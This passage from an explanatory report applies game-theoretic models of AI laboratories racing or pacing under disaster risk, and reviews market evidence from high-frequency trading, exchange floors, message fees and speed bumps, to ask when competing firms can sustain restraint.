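A second cutoff applies to a firm whose rival never slows down. If the leader slows from racing to pacing, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the risk λ until the rival catches up. Racing is therefore the best reply to a racing rival as long as λ is below (1 − g)α.

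Suppose that a year of racing raises a firm's profit by about 20% and cuts its rival's by about 10%, that developing safely is half as fast as racing, and that the discount rate is 15%. With these invented numbers, the two cutoffs are 5% and 10% a year.

| Yearly risk of disaster when ahead of safety | Value if both race (years of current profit) | Value if both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
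| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Racing only |
| 7.5% | 8 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 5.9 | 10 | Pacing only |

At 3%, no promise to pace for ever is believable, because either firm can secure at least the value of the race by racing. Both firms prefer the race, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders would want them to slow down, but the firms' profits don't include outsiders' losses in a disaster.

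At 7.5% the firms are in Game B from the first section. Both would rather pace, but each does better by racing if the other races. A firm that slows down alone gives up 10 percentage points of profit growth a year and avoids at most 7.5 points of risk. If both slow down, each gives up only 5 points of growth, because its rival's progress, which reduces its profit, slows as well. In this case, the claim that a firm can step back only if its competitors do is almost exactly right.

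At 12%, a leader prefers to slow down for a while even if its rival never will, so always racing is no longer its best strategy.

### Why pausing alone can pay

The risk depends only on the leader's capability. When the leader slows down, the follower catches up and must then decide whether to take the lead and endanger its own profits. If it prefers to keep pace instead, the former leader has given up a temporary advantage for lasting safety.

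Slowing down may cost the leader little even when its rival doesn't follow. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle region where the leader is level with safety and its rival is slightly behind. If the rival is one that always races, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing until the rival catches up, compared with 0.3448 by racing from the start, a loss of 1.5%.

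Their more general argument covers strategies that depend on everything the firms have done so far. Suppose two firms are level and one pauses. The other now controls the risk. It too would lose everything in a disaster, so it has a reason to let safety catch up. Its caution also protects the firm that paused. Either firm can count on this protection, so neither will accept an outcome worth less to it than pausing. Applying the same reasoning at an earlier date, with the roles reversed, raises this minimum again. Very dangerous races can't give both firms that minimum, which limits the probability of disaster by any given date. The proof requires safety to advance at more than half of full speed and firms to discount the future at a rate above α, so it doesn't cover the invented numbers above.

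### Faster safety, patience and secrecy

Faster progress on safety favours restraint, because pacing then gives up less growth. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed in the example, the cutoffs would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%. But if the risk starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance from safety, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

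Patience does not affect the cutoffs when the risk is constant. When the risk grows with distance, it is highest late in the race, and patient firms give that later risk more weight.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that develop models internally and reveal them only on deployment, after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can build a lead for the whole lag before its rival notices. With the invented numbers in their formula, pacing holds with a lag of up to about 6.3 years if the risk is 7.5%, but only up to about 2.1 years if it is 6%. At 5% it fails with any lag, and above 10% it holds however long the lag is. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the firms have only a little to gain from pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the laboratories could shorten the lag.

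Faster detection of a rival's choices can also make restraint harder. In the earlier model of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that stopping is permanent and that each firm suspects its rival may never stop. Firms can try to stop together on a known date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Quick detection helps the firm that stops first, since a willing rival will soon see it and stop too. But it undermines the joint date, because each firm loses little by waiting until it has seen its rival stop. In one example, each firm gives its rival only about an 8% chance of being willing to stop. The firms can stop together only if detection is slower than a certain speed, and stopping first is worth the risk only once detection is about four times faster than that.

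### From laboratories to firms that use agents

In these models, restraint depends on competitors seeing what the others do and responding before a cheater gains much. Each competitor must also stand to lose something if restraint fails, and restraint is easier when there are few of them. US stock exchanges come close to meeting all these conditions. AI laboratories meet some of them, and firms that only use agents meet fewer.

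The biggest difference between the Fudenberg–Koh model and real companies is who bears the loss. In the model, a disaster wipes out the firm that caused it. When a real company's agent makes a bad mistake, much of the harm may fall on customers or trading partners, and rivals may gain business. In the AI Layoff Trap, each of ten firms loses only a tenth of the sales that its own automation destroys.

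A loss that hits only the careless firm can also support restraint, but it may have to be very likely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a calculation for two developers who are either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe developers earn 59 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 121.6 and its safe rival earns 5.4. If both are unsafe, they earn 68 each. Unsafe developers earn these amounts only if they avoid a private disaster that would cost them everything. Mutual safety is stable only if the chance of that disaster is at least 51.5%, and mutual unsafety remains stable up to 92.1%. The payoffs come from an experimental game, but few firms that install a customer-service agent are likely to face a risk that high.

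A firm that uses agents also has little influence over any shared risk. In the Fudenberg–Koh model, a follower that slows down doesn't reduce the danger. A retailer that switches off its agents is in a similar position, because the AI models behind them keep improving without it.

Rivals would also find it hard to check on one another. An exchange publishes its matching rules, and a laboratory eventually releases its models. An insurance company's competitors can see its prices, but not whether a person or an agent set them.

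Firms using agents could meet the condition of quick retaliation most easily. A firm that has kept its software in working order can switch it back on within minutes, although customers who left in the meantime may not return. But the threat to deploy agents deters only rivals who haven't deployed them yet. Once everyone is using agents, a firm that wants to stop has to move its rivals from one stable outcome to another. Models of this kind identify which outcomes can last, but they explain much less about how firms would get from racing each other to holding back.

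Restraint also depends on the number of competitors. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much an extra month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard before a laboratory will accept it. Cumulative hazard is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole race, so 1% a month for a year comes to 0.12, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. The required reduction is 0.050 with two laboratories, 0.083 with three and 0.106 with four, compared with 0.0025 when three laboratories are under a common rule. Each additional competitor leaves a laboratory bearing a smaller share of the danger it creates and gives it another rival to take business from. This assumes that the industry's total risk at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each newcomer adds its own risk instead, individual laboratories may slow down,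 though total risk still rises in the cases Gan examines. Gan's laboratories choose their speed only once, so the model excludes the retaliation that might sustain restraint in a small group. Restraint would be harder among several hundred firms using agents, with or without retaliation.

The models therefore apply better to the few companies that supply agents, or to marketplaces where agents meet, than to the many firms that use them. Even there, the comparison with exchanges is imperfect. A batch-auction exchange wins customers because slowing the race removes a cost they were paying, but a supplier that slowed its agents would offer a worse product to any firm that wanted speed. It could expect to gain business only where the race costs its users more than their speed earns them.

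## Market records of firms that stayed slow or stayed human

In theory, a trading firm that lets its rivals get ahead might lose a great deal or almost nothing. Market records narrow that range for slower firms. They earned less than the fastest ones, but several stayed slow for years and kept trading. The evidence is weaker for firms that relied on people, because most of those people worked on exchange floors, which declined for several reasons at once.

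### Seeing who lost the race

An exchange publishes the offers, cancellations and trades that change its order book. If a firm tries to snipe an outdated offer and arrives too late, the order book does not change, so the attempt does not appear in the public record. But the exchange sends the firm a private message reporting the failure. Snipers usually send orders that must be filled immediately or cancelled, and a sniper that arrives too late is told that its order has expired. A market maker that tries to cancel too late gets a rejection. Anyone who has these messages can identify the firms that lost as well as those that won.

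Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, examined 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, covering the 350 largest listed UK companies over 43 trading days in 2015. Britain's financial regulator had required the exchange to supply the messages. The paper counts a race when at least two participants act on the same share at the same price, at least one of them tries to trade, and some succeed while others fail. The messages must also arrive so close together that neither sender could be reacting to the other. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to answer a message, and the fastest firms took at least another 29 to respond. The window for a race therefore averaged about 200 microseconds.

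The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would arrive within even 500 microseconds of each other. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but tiny variations in the exchange's computers reversed the order. All the races in an average FTSE 100 share took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day and accounted for 22% of its trading volume.

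The average race was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner's trade showed a loss one second later. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and more than 80% of the defeats, as one would expect if a few firms are about equally fast and take turns winning. The most successful firm won 21% of races and lost another 18%.

These shares of race wins roughly indicate how much a firm would lose by no longer racing. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races in UK stocks are worth about £60 million a year in total. If profits are proportional to wins, the most successful firm made about £13 million a year from racing, before the cost of its equipment and engineers. The firms ranked seventh to tenth each won 2% to 4% of races, worth £1 million to £2 million a year. Most other firms won so few races that they would have lost almost nothing by leaving.

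The estimates depend on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. In the main version, a market design that eliminated races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. With other time windows and minimum numbers of participants, the figure ranges from 7% to 42%.

Slow firms have not disappeared from these markets. Participants outside the top six supplied 58% of the value traded in races but took only about 20%. Four of the top six were mostly snipers, taking about five times as much as they supplied. The most common trade in a race, about a third of the total, was between one of these four and a participant outside the top six.

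This fits an extension of the sniping model in which slow firms also quote prices and, as in the earlier example, just break even. In London, both the fastest firms and everyone else lost money on average when they supplied shares in races, and earned a modest amount when they supplied them outside races. But the group outside the top six may include ordinary investors and their brokers as well as slower trading firms, and those investors could accept a loss in a race because they wanted the trade for other reasons. The 58% is therefore good evidence that slow participants keep trading, but weaker evidence that a slow market maker can earn enough to stay in business.

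### Rank and revenue

Budish and colleagues found that the brief price gaps between Chicago and New York described earlier yielded a median profit of about 0.08 index points per unit traded from 2005 to 2011. About a thousand of these gaps appeared each day, together worth some $75 million a year, and their number depended almost entirely on how much prices were moving. A firm had to keep upgrading to catch them. By 2013 microwave links had cut the round trip between the cities to 8.5 milliseconds, so a firm that had paid for the 13-millisecond cable three years earlier and had not upgraded since received Chicago's prices about 2 milliseconds later than firms using microwave.

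Those figures describe a whole market. The best data on individual firms' income come from Sweden, where the financial regulator records every trade and the firms involved. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, used these records to follow 16 high-frequency trading firms in 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. They measured each firm's speed by how soon it could react after another trader accepted one of its offers, using its fastest reactions each month.

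The firms outside the five fastest earned about 10,900 kronor a day on average from these shares. Firms in the top five earned another 15,500 kronor, about $2,000 at the exchange rate of late 2014, and the fastest firm earned 24,600 more beyond that. Once Baron and colleagues took this ranking into account, a firm's speed in microseconds no longer had a statistically significant effect on its revenue. Faster firms earned more by getting to more trades, and didn't earn reliably more on each krona traded.

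Profit follows relative speed, as the theory of sniping predicts. This supports part of the claim about competitors, since a rival's upgrade can cost a firm money even if the firm's own equipment works as well as ever. It also means that the fastest firm has a lot to lose by slowing down, while a firm already outside the top five would lose little by falling from eighth to twelfth.

Many firms seem to have accepted being slower than the leaders. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014, and the rest of the top five nearly caught up with it. The average across all firms stayed at about 25 milliseconds, which by 2014 was about 2,500 times the fastest firm's time. When the Stockholm exchange offered a faster connection in 2012, only about half of the members who could upgrade did so immediately.

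Competition meant that a firm had to trade more to keep its income. From early 2010 to late 2014, the firms' combined trading volume tripled, while their revenue per million kronor traded fell from about 100 kronor to 44. Average revenue per firm fell only slightly over the period. A firm that had kept its 2010 volume and earned the 2014 average rate would have lost more than half its revenue.

A firm that slows down also saves money, but perhaps not much. Baron and colleagues collected the public accounts of several trading firms. At three US firms, Virtu, GETCO and KCG, communications, data and equipment cost between 8% and 26% of trading revenue, depending on the year. That is well short of the sniping model's prediction that firms spend the whole prize on speed. But the summarised accounts don't appear to include salaries, and engineers may be the largest expense of being fast. If the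 gap is real, a leading firm would lose more by withdrawing than the model implies, because lower costs wouldn't make up for most of the lost revenue.

### What happened to firms that fell behind

Comparing fast firms with slow ones is a weak test of speed, because a well-run firm may be both faster and better at everything else. Baron and colleagues therefore looked at two upgrades to the Stockholm exchange's connections, in March 2011 and September 2012. Three firms rose in the speed ranking afterwards and four fell. The table shows the average firm in each group in the month before the upgrade and in the second full month after it.

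| | Daily revenue before (kronor) | Daily revenue after (kronor) | Daily volume before (million kronor) | Daily volume after (million kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that rose in rank | 9,537 | 52,770 | 416 | 537 |
| Firms that fell in rank | 31,557 | 32,811 | 449 | 398 |

The firms that fell in rank traded about 11% less, but their revenue hardly changed. Gains by the firms that moved up account for nearly all of the difference between the groups. On this evidence, firms that fell behind lost more through missed growth than through any drop in existing income.

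With only seven firms, even the fall in volume could be due to chance, and Baron and colleagues call the results suggestive. Revenue in this industry also varies widely. The 16 firms together earned twice as much per day in the first half of 2011 as in the previous half-year, so a firm with flat revenue may have been losing share to the others. Dropping a place or two in the ranking is also a much smaller change than giving up speed altogether.

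The firms that did give up are mostly missing from the data. In London, a firm that is far too slow can see from the order book that the offer has gone, so it may not send a message. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses such cases. The Swedish study includes only firms that traded at least 10 million kronor a day on at least 50 days, which excluded nine of the 25 firms that described themselves as high-frequency traders. Some of the nine may have tried and failed, while others may never have been much interested in Swedish shares.

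This probably makes the losses from being slow look smaller than they are. The slow firms that remain in the data are the ones that found a way to stay in business, perhaps by holding positions longer or by trading on better forecasts. A firm whose whole business was sniping would have no such alternative and would be more likely to leave the market before anyone measured its losses.

The Swedish data come closest to recording failure among new entrants. In its second month of trading a share, a new entrant earned about 3,000 kronor a day less from it than established firms did, and reacted about 135 milliseconds more slowly. New entrants were also more likely to stop trading that share. But they lacked experience as well as speed, and "exit" in this data only means a firm's last day of trading one share. A firm might stop because it kept losing to faster rivals, because it had a better use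 for its money, or because a manager who favoured Swedish shares had left. None of the 16 firms is known to have handed its trading back to people.

### Two trading floors that lost

The evidence on human traders comes mostly from the history of exchanges. The most famous case is the competition for trade in futures on German government bonds (Bunds). In the 1990s LIFFE in London, where traders shouted and signalled in pits, competed with the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB) in Frankfurt, where they used screens. London had the larger share for most of the decade, but by the end of 1998 almost all the trade had moved to Frankfurt. LIFFE switched to screens and closed its last pits in 2000.

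The screens had been running for years before the market moved, so being electronic was not enough by itself. Cantillon and Yin (2010), in *Competition between Exchanges*, studied which financial groups joined each exchange between 1990 and 1999, and they attribute the move more to costs, customers and liquidity than to an advantage of machines over people.

German banks backed the DTB and gave it an initial volume of trade. The DTB then attracted traders who cared less about liquidity or preferred its other products, along with many newcomers who had belonged to neither exchange and could afford its lower membership costs. The Bund accounted for only 10% to 17% of the extra profit from membership, so firms decided whether to join mostly for other reasons.

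Frankfurt also faced the usual problem that few traders want to be the first to move to a new marketplace. Cantillon and Yin estimate that the DTB would have needed a discount that was large relative to its transaction fees to compensate traders for its thinner market at the start. Traders who cared most about liquidity would have needed about twice the discount of those who cared least. Once enough trade has left the old market, each departure makes it less useful to those who remain. Membership changed gradually over the decade, but trading shifted abruptly. According to a March 2000 article published by the Association of Corporate Treasurers, the conventional wisdom had been that only one exchange per time zone could survive in a given contract.

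This resembles Game B from the first section. A trader could stay in the London pit only while enough others stayed. The pressure came from where everyone else was trading, so a rival pit in Frankfurt would have had much the same effect. If the banks had favoured London instead, liquidity could have protected the human floor for longer.

Automation may still have mattered indirectly. Screens can make membership cheaper, since an exchange doesn't need floor space for each new trader. They also let people trade from abroad. Cantillon and Yin could examine access from abroad because regulators allowed it in stages. They found that it had only a marginal effect on membership, smaller than their estimate for waiving the admission fee. They didn't separate the effect of screens from the other differences between the exchanges, so the advantage of automation itself remains unmeasured.

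Traders could also use both exchanges, either by joining both or by reaching one through a broker. Cantillon and Yin find that belonging to both exchanges delayed the final shift to Frankfurt by a few years, apparently because it let firms keep their access to London while they tried Frankfurt.

The specialists of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) declined in the 2000s. Each specialist managed the trading in particular shares from a post on the floor, matching brokers' orders and trading with its own money when buyers or sellers were missing. In 2001 US exchanges began to price shares in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar, which narrowed the spreads that specialists earned. From 2007, federal rules known as Regulation NMS let other markets ignore an exchange's better price unless a computer could trade on it automatically. The NYSE automated most of its trading around the same time,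 and in 2008 it replaced the specialists with "designated market makers", who have fewer privileges and work largely through algorithms. The exchange's share of trading in its own listed companies fell from roughly 80% in 2005 to about 25% in 2009.

Faster electronic rivals clearly took business from the floor. But the 2007 rules gave automatic prices a legal advantage just as those rivals were growing, and narrower spreads would have hurt specialists even if every competitor had been human. Nobody can observe how specialists would have fared under the old rules. Their history is a better example of the combined effect of regulation and competition than of competition alone.

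### Where people still trade

The NYSE kept some people on its floor, and the pandemic let economists test whether they were useful. The exchange suspended floor trading on 23 March 2020 and began to reopen the floor on 26 May (Congressional Research Service, *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor*, 2020). *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared the shares that lost their floor traders with a control group over the same period, so that the general market panic would affect both. Spreads and pricing errors rose in the shares that lost their floor traders. An earlier announcement from the UB School of Management, *Not so fast, robots*, put the increase in pricing errors at 2% to 6%.

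Roesch gives two reasons in that announcement. People on a floor pass on information that electronic systems don't carry, and clients can give a broker some discretion over how to handle an order. The exchange reopened the floor in two partial stages, and the three economists used the differences between them to check the explanation. They conclude that meeting in person helps information spread.

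The closing auction sets the day's final price and handles more than 10% of trading volume. On the NYSE, floor brokers have almost exclusive access to it in its last ten minutes. Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, found that the NYSE's closing auctions produced less efficient prices than those of its all-electronic rival Nasdaq before the pandemic, and that the NYSE's prices became more efficient when the floor shut. The NYSE's own study, described in Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*, found instead that floor traders narrow spreads, especially at the close. The exchange has a commercial interest in that finding because the floor sets it apart from its competitors.

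The two academic studies can both be right. Floor traders may improve prices during the day because of what they know, and worsen the closing auction because they have a privilege other traders lack. If so, their survival is only partly evidence that people can compete with machines, because the exchange's rules also protect them. They also use machines themselves, since nearly everything around them is electronic. The NYSE didn't lose significant market share while its floor traders were temporarily absent, Lincoln Daily News reports, so customers either didn't notice the worse prices or didn't think them worth moving for.

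Human trading has lasted better where orders are hard to standardise. Cboe, the Chicago options exchange, still has a floor where brokers negotiate trades that combine several contracts. Edward Tilly, then its chief executive, said in 2020 that the floor would close when customers, not management, decided it was no longer useful. Dealers also still arrange some very large trades by telephone or private message, because a large order displayed on an exchange can move the price before it is filled. In both cases the customer is paying for judgement or discretion, and a few milliseconds make little difference. A firm in such a market can keep its people with little disadvantage. That is little help to a market maker in ordinary shares, whose customers want the best price immediately.

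Big investors have another way to avoid the speed race. A pension fund that wants to buy a million shares can hire a broker whose algorithm splits the order into small pieces and trades them over hours or days, so the fund doesn't need fast equipment of its own. Aquilina and colleagues tested a theory that such algorithms sometimes set off races themselves, by posting an offer so attractive that fast firms rush to accept it. About 12% of the London races fitted the pattern. The investor may not mind, since it wanted to trade anyway.

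Sniping adds about £530 to the cost of a £10 million order, by the London estimates, out of a total of just over £3,000 for crossing the spread. That is far less than the cost of building a high-frequency trading operation, so the fund can easily decide to stay out of the race whatever its competitors do. But although the fund doesn't run the agents itself, its broker's algorithm still acts for it, and a broker that switched its algorithm off would probably lose the fund's business to one that hadn't.

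## Natural experiments in which many traders slowed together

Bad weather, a regulator's fee and the rules of several exchanges have each slowed many traders at once. These cases help show what happens when all firms slow down, which comparing fast firms with slow ones cannot. Trading became cheaper in some cases and more expensive in others, depending mainly on whether snipers or market makers were slowed.

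### Rain between Chicago and New York

From the end of 2010, a small group of firms sent prices between Chicago and New York through chains of microwave towers, about 30% faster than by cable. Other firms couldn't simply build their own, because the US communications regulator restricted the number of licences. Heavy rain or snow on the route disrupts microwaves. The microwave firms then have to stop trading or switch to cable, and lose their lead until the weather improves.

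In *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, Shkilko and Sokolov (2020) treated each spell of bad weather as an experiment. According to a 2016 draft of the paper, they took readings every 15 minutes from 83 weather stations along the route in 2011 and 2012. They matched these with New York trading in 100 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares or other assets that trade like a single share. Then they compared each fund in wet weather with the same fund at other times, adjusting for market volatility. The heaviest weather covered about a tenth of the intervals and lasted 49 minutes on average.

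The main measure is *price impact*, how far the price moves against a market maker in the 15 seconds after a trade. Sniping increases it, because a sniper already knows which way the price is going. In the heaviest weather, price impact fell by about 7%, and the cost of trading fell by up to about 5%. The number of trades also fell, presumably because snipers had fewer opportunities.

Bad weather might also affect traders' moods, so Shkilko and Sokolov repeated the test using only precipitation in Ohio, where all the networks pass but few financial firms work. The results held. They also found that broken links made no difference to futures trading in Chicago, as expected, because news about these funds travels almost entirely from Chicago to New York.

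Market makers lost less to snipers in bad weather, but their income per trade still fell, so they passed on more than they saved. Perhaps traders who had kept away from the best prices began to compete for business, or the microwave firms switched from sniping to quoting. The data don't identify individual traders, so they can't show whether either explanation is right, how much a microwave firm lost on a rainy day, or whether it lost less than it would have by slowing down alone.

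In the winter of 2012–13, one network operator stopped selling capacity to a few firms and began selling the latest prices to anyone for a small fee. Others soon copied it. After that, rain no longer had a measurable effect on New York trading, which is good evidence that the earlier effect came from the speed gap. Shkilko and Sokolov also compared the three months before the change with three months after it. Price impact, trading costs and volatility fell, and trading in the 100 funds increased. This comparison is weaker than the rain comparison because it covers a single event and much else could have changed over the same months.

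Rain slowed the fastest traders and the new service sped up the others, and both made trading cheaper. The gap between traders seems to matter more than their absolute speed. This fits the earlier sniping example, where a market maker needed a wider spread against faster rivals than against equally fast ones. The new service narrowed the gap without any agreement among trading firms, because one supplier changed what it sold and its competitors followed. Budish and colleagues expect exchanges to follow in a similar way once one of them adopts batch auctions.

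### A fee on every message

On 1 April 2012, IIROC, which then supervised Canadian share trading, began charging for every message sent to an exchange, including cancellations. Until then it had funded its surveillance by charging only for completed trades.

Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, compared trading in the shares of 248 companies in March and April of that year. Using February data, they had identified 94 of the 3,516 trader identities on the Toronto exchange as especially heavy message senders. These 94 sent about 82% of all messages, and their messages fell by 31% after the fee began. A second study of the same fee, *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019), found that high-frequency traders' daily messages fell by about 20%.

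The fee was small, roughly $0.00022 per message. The average heavy sender sent 250,000 messages a day, which would have cost about $55. But nobody knew this in advance, because IIROC charged each participant according to its share of all messages and didn't publish the total. If some firms cut back, the rest would have to cover more of the bill, so each message became more expensive as rivals sent fewer. Cutting back was therefore a strategic complement, in the first section's terms. Malinova and colleagues believe uncertainty about the bill explains why such a small charge had such a large effect.

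This shared slowdown made trading more expensive. Bid-ask spreads widened by 9%, and price impact rose. Market makers didn't benefit from the wider spreads, because they lost even more to traders with fresher information.

The opposite results in the two experiments make sense because they slowed different kinds of traders. In the New York funds, the microwave firms mostly used their speed to trade against other people's offers. The heavy senders in Toronto did 74% of their trading through their own offers, which they had to cancel and replace whenever news arrived. A market maker that updates its prices less often leaves more outdated offers for others to trade against, so it needs a wider spread. Snipers need far fewer messages per trade, so the fee burdened them much less.

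The Canadian evidence is weaker than the rain study. It compares one month before the fee with one month after, adjusting for market volatility, but has no comparison group of traders who were exempt from the fee. Malinova and colleagues point out that US message traffic did not drop noticeably at the time, which makes a wider cause less likely. The estimates also vary between versions of the paper. The 2013 draft found no significant change in the spreads small investors paid when they traded immediately. Another version, Malinova, Park and Riordan's *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (2012), reports that small investors paid 9% more and that market-wide spreads rose by 13%. Both versions found that trading became more expensive overall, but the effect on small investors is uncertain.

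The message fee has lasted. IIROC's successor, CIRO, still includes message processing fees in its model for charging participants in the share market.

### How a delay on one exchange hurts traders on another

A *speed bump* is a short delay that an exchange imposes on some or all incoming orders. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced one on 21 September 2015. It had proposed a random delay of 5 to 25 milliseconds, but the Ontario Securities Commission's *Notice of Commission Approval of Proposed Changes to Alpha Exchange Inc* (2015) allowed only 1 to 3 milliseconds. Market makers could place and cancel offers without delay if they paid a higher fee and the offers were large enough.

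This gave market makers on Alpha time to escape snipers, but it also let them avoid trading with ordinary large investors. A fund that wants more shares than any single exchange has on offer sends orders to several at once. The order to Alpha had to wait while the others traded. A fast market maker on Alpha could see those trades, guess that more buying was coming, and cancel its offers to sell. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017) found in *The Value of a Millisecond* that large orders could get only 34% of the shares that Alpha displayed, compared with 85% before the change.

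An invented example shows how the harm spreads. Suppose two large orders are each split between two exchanges, and the price moves by 4 cents after each one. Each exchange also receives six small orders, which don't move the price. As before, h is half the spread. A market maker earns h on each small order and loses 4 − h on its part of each large one, so it breaks even when 6h = 2(4 − h), or h = 1 cent.

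Now one exchange adds a delay that lets its market makers avoid both large orders, and it attracts half of the other exchange's small orders. Market makers on the ordinary exchange have only three small orders to cover their losses on the same two large ones, so they break even when 3h = 2(4 − h), which makes h 1.6 cents. Market makers on the delayed exchange could charge much less, but if they alone had the best price, large orders would reach them first and they would get no warning. They do better to match the other exchange's price and keep the difference, so every investor pays the wider spread.

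Chen and colleagues found much the same pattern in Canada. After the change, Alpha was almost never the only exchange offering the best price. Price impact fell on Alpha from 2.94 cents to 2.13 but rose on the other main exchanges. To separate the effect of the delay from that of a fee change on Alpha the same day, the researchers compared Alpha with CX-2, a rival with nearly identical fees. Trading costs on the two were similar when no exempt offers were waiting on Alpha, but differed when exempt offers were present.

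Anderson, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, studied the same event and found no harm to the market as a whole.

| | Chen and colleagues | Anderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shares studied | 232 | 240 |
| Period | Ten weeks on each side of the change | July to December 2015, leaving out four weeks around the change |
| Data | Public trades and quotes, with some brokers' identities | The regulator's records, which identify individual trading desks |
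| Main comparisons | CX-2, earlier changes to other exchanges' fees, and US shares | Earlier Canadian trading and matched US shares |
| Cost of trading across all exchanges | Quoted spread up by 0.24 cents, or about 7% | No material change |
| Quantity | 17% more shares on offer at the best price, but more trades ran out of them | Average trade about 5% larger |

They disagree partly about which small investors moved. In the example, the ordinary exchange suffers because it loses small orders. Anderson and colleagues could identify small investors' orders more reliably, and found that Alpha took them mainly from exchanges with similar fees, not from the largest exchange. Chen and colleagues had a better comparison for isolating the effect of the delay. Markets Media put Alpha's share of trades at only about 5.4%, so even a large effect on Alpha could be hard to detect across the whole market.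 It seems fairly clear that Alpha's market makers avoided large orders, but much less clear how much this cost anyone else. In February 2018, the Ontario regulator concluded that it didn't need to act, according to Investment Executive.

In July 2023 Alpha replaced its random delay, the part of the design that had caused most of the trouble, with a fixed delay of 1 millisecond (TMX Group, *TSX Alpha Exchange Receives Regulatory Approval Regarding its Static Order Processing Delay*, 2023). Investors can plan around a fixed delay by sending the Alpha order a millisecond before the others, so that all the orders arrive together. According to TSX's *Alpha* (2023), the proportion of shares that institutions succeeded in buying or selling on Alpha, out of those they tried to trade, rose from 75% to 87%. For small investors it rose from 86% to 91%. Prices moved against Alpha's market makers more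 often after a trade. TSX belongs to the same group as Alpha and had no comparison exchange, but these changes are what one would expect if Chen and colleagues were right about how market makers had used the random delay.

### What regulators allowed and refused

IEX, a US exchange that also has a speed bump, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. For publicly displayed orders, the delay applies to cancellations as well as purchases. If every message arrives 350 microseconds later, the same firm still wins each race, as Chen and colleagues point out about any fixed delay that applies equally to everyone. A random delay could be worse, since a firm could send many copies of an order hoping that one gets a short delay.

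IEX protects investors mainly through hidden orders whose price follows the best price on other exchanges. IEX updates that price itself, without waiting for a delayed message, so the price has already moved when a sniper's order arrives. Chen and colleagues therefore classify the delay as unequal in practice. About 80% of IEX's trading was hidden in 2017, when its share of the US market was about 2%.

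The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved IEX as an exchange in 2016. The main obstacle to approval was the rule against ignoring a better price on another exchange, which traders can't follow if a delay keeps them from reaching that price promptly. The SEC decided that a delay of less than a millisecond was too short to defeat the rule's purpose.

The SEC was more cautious about delays that openly favoured market makers. The Chicago Stock Exchange proposed a 350-microsecond delay that exempted approved market makers, who would have to meet minimum standards for quoting. SEC staff approved the plan on 18 October 2017, but the commissioners put it on hold eight days later. The exchange's new owner withdrew the plan before they reached a decision, so the SEC never gave final reasons.

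Cboe proposed something similar in 2019 for EDGA, one of its smaller exchanges. Orders that would trade immediately would wait up to 4 milliseconds, while market makers could cancel at once. The SEC refused in February 2020, finding that EDGA had not shown the delay was narrow enough for its stated purpose of stopping sniping. The delay would have applied to everyone who traded against a waiting offer, including investors without a speed advantage, and so might discriminate unfairly. Later that year the SEC let IEX add a displayed order that moves to a safer price only when a formula predicts that the market is about to change. The trading firm Citadel Securities sued over the approval and lost in 2022.

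The SEC's objection to EDGA is much like the complaint about Alpha. A delay on all buyers and sellers gives a market maker a chance to back out of its offer to anyone, while a narrower design helps it mostly when its price is out of date.

Regulators elsewhere have accepted broader protection. In 2019 Eurex, the German derivatives exchange, began to delay orders that would trade immediately in some share options. The delay was 1 millisecond for German options and 3 for French ones, and market makers could change their prices in the meantime. Eurex later extended it to more options. An exchange that handles most of the trading in a contract is less able to push harm onto rivals, because a large investor has fewer other places to trade first. But market makers can still react to related prices and avoid well-informed customers.

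Some currency platforms use a *latency floor*, which makes small differences in speed worthless. EBS, for example, has collected orders over a few milliseconds and released them in random order. A firm that is one millisecond faster then gains little or nothing, although a much slower firm's orders can still arrive too late to be included in the group.

Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule* reported that the US SEC proposed in 2026 to abolish the rule about other exchanges' better prices, a rule its chairman called "a grave misstep". Without the rule, the SEC would have less reason to ask whether a delayed price is promptly available, but traders could also ignore a slow exchange more easily. Canada offers some evidence on this, because its regulator removed the equivalent protection from Alpha as a condition of approving its delay. Alpha's share of trading dropped from about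 15% to 4% around the relaunch, then recovered to 8–9% within about three months. Chen and colleagues attribute little of what happened to the loss of protection. Brokers still had a duty to seek the best result for their clients, so they had reason to use Alpha when its prices were competitive.

### Batch auctions in practice

Taiwan's stock exchange used batch auctions for years. Until 23 March 2020, it collected orders and matched them every five seconds. The auctions covered the whole exchange, so traders could not avoid them by trading the same shares in a faster order book. The exchange then moved to continuous trading, which it presented as a way to bring Taiwan into line with other major markets.

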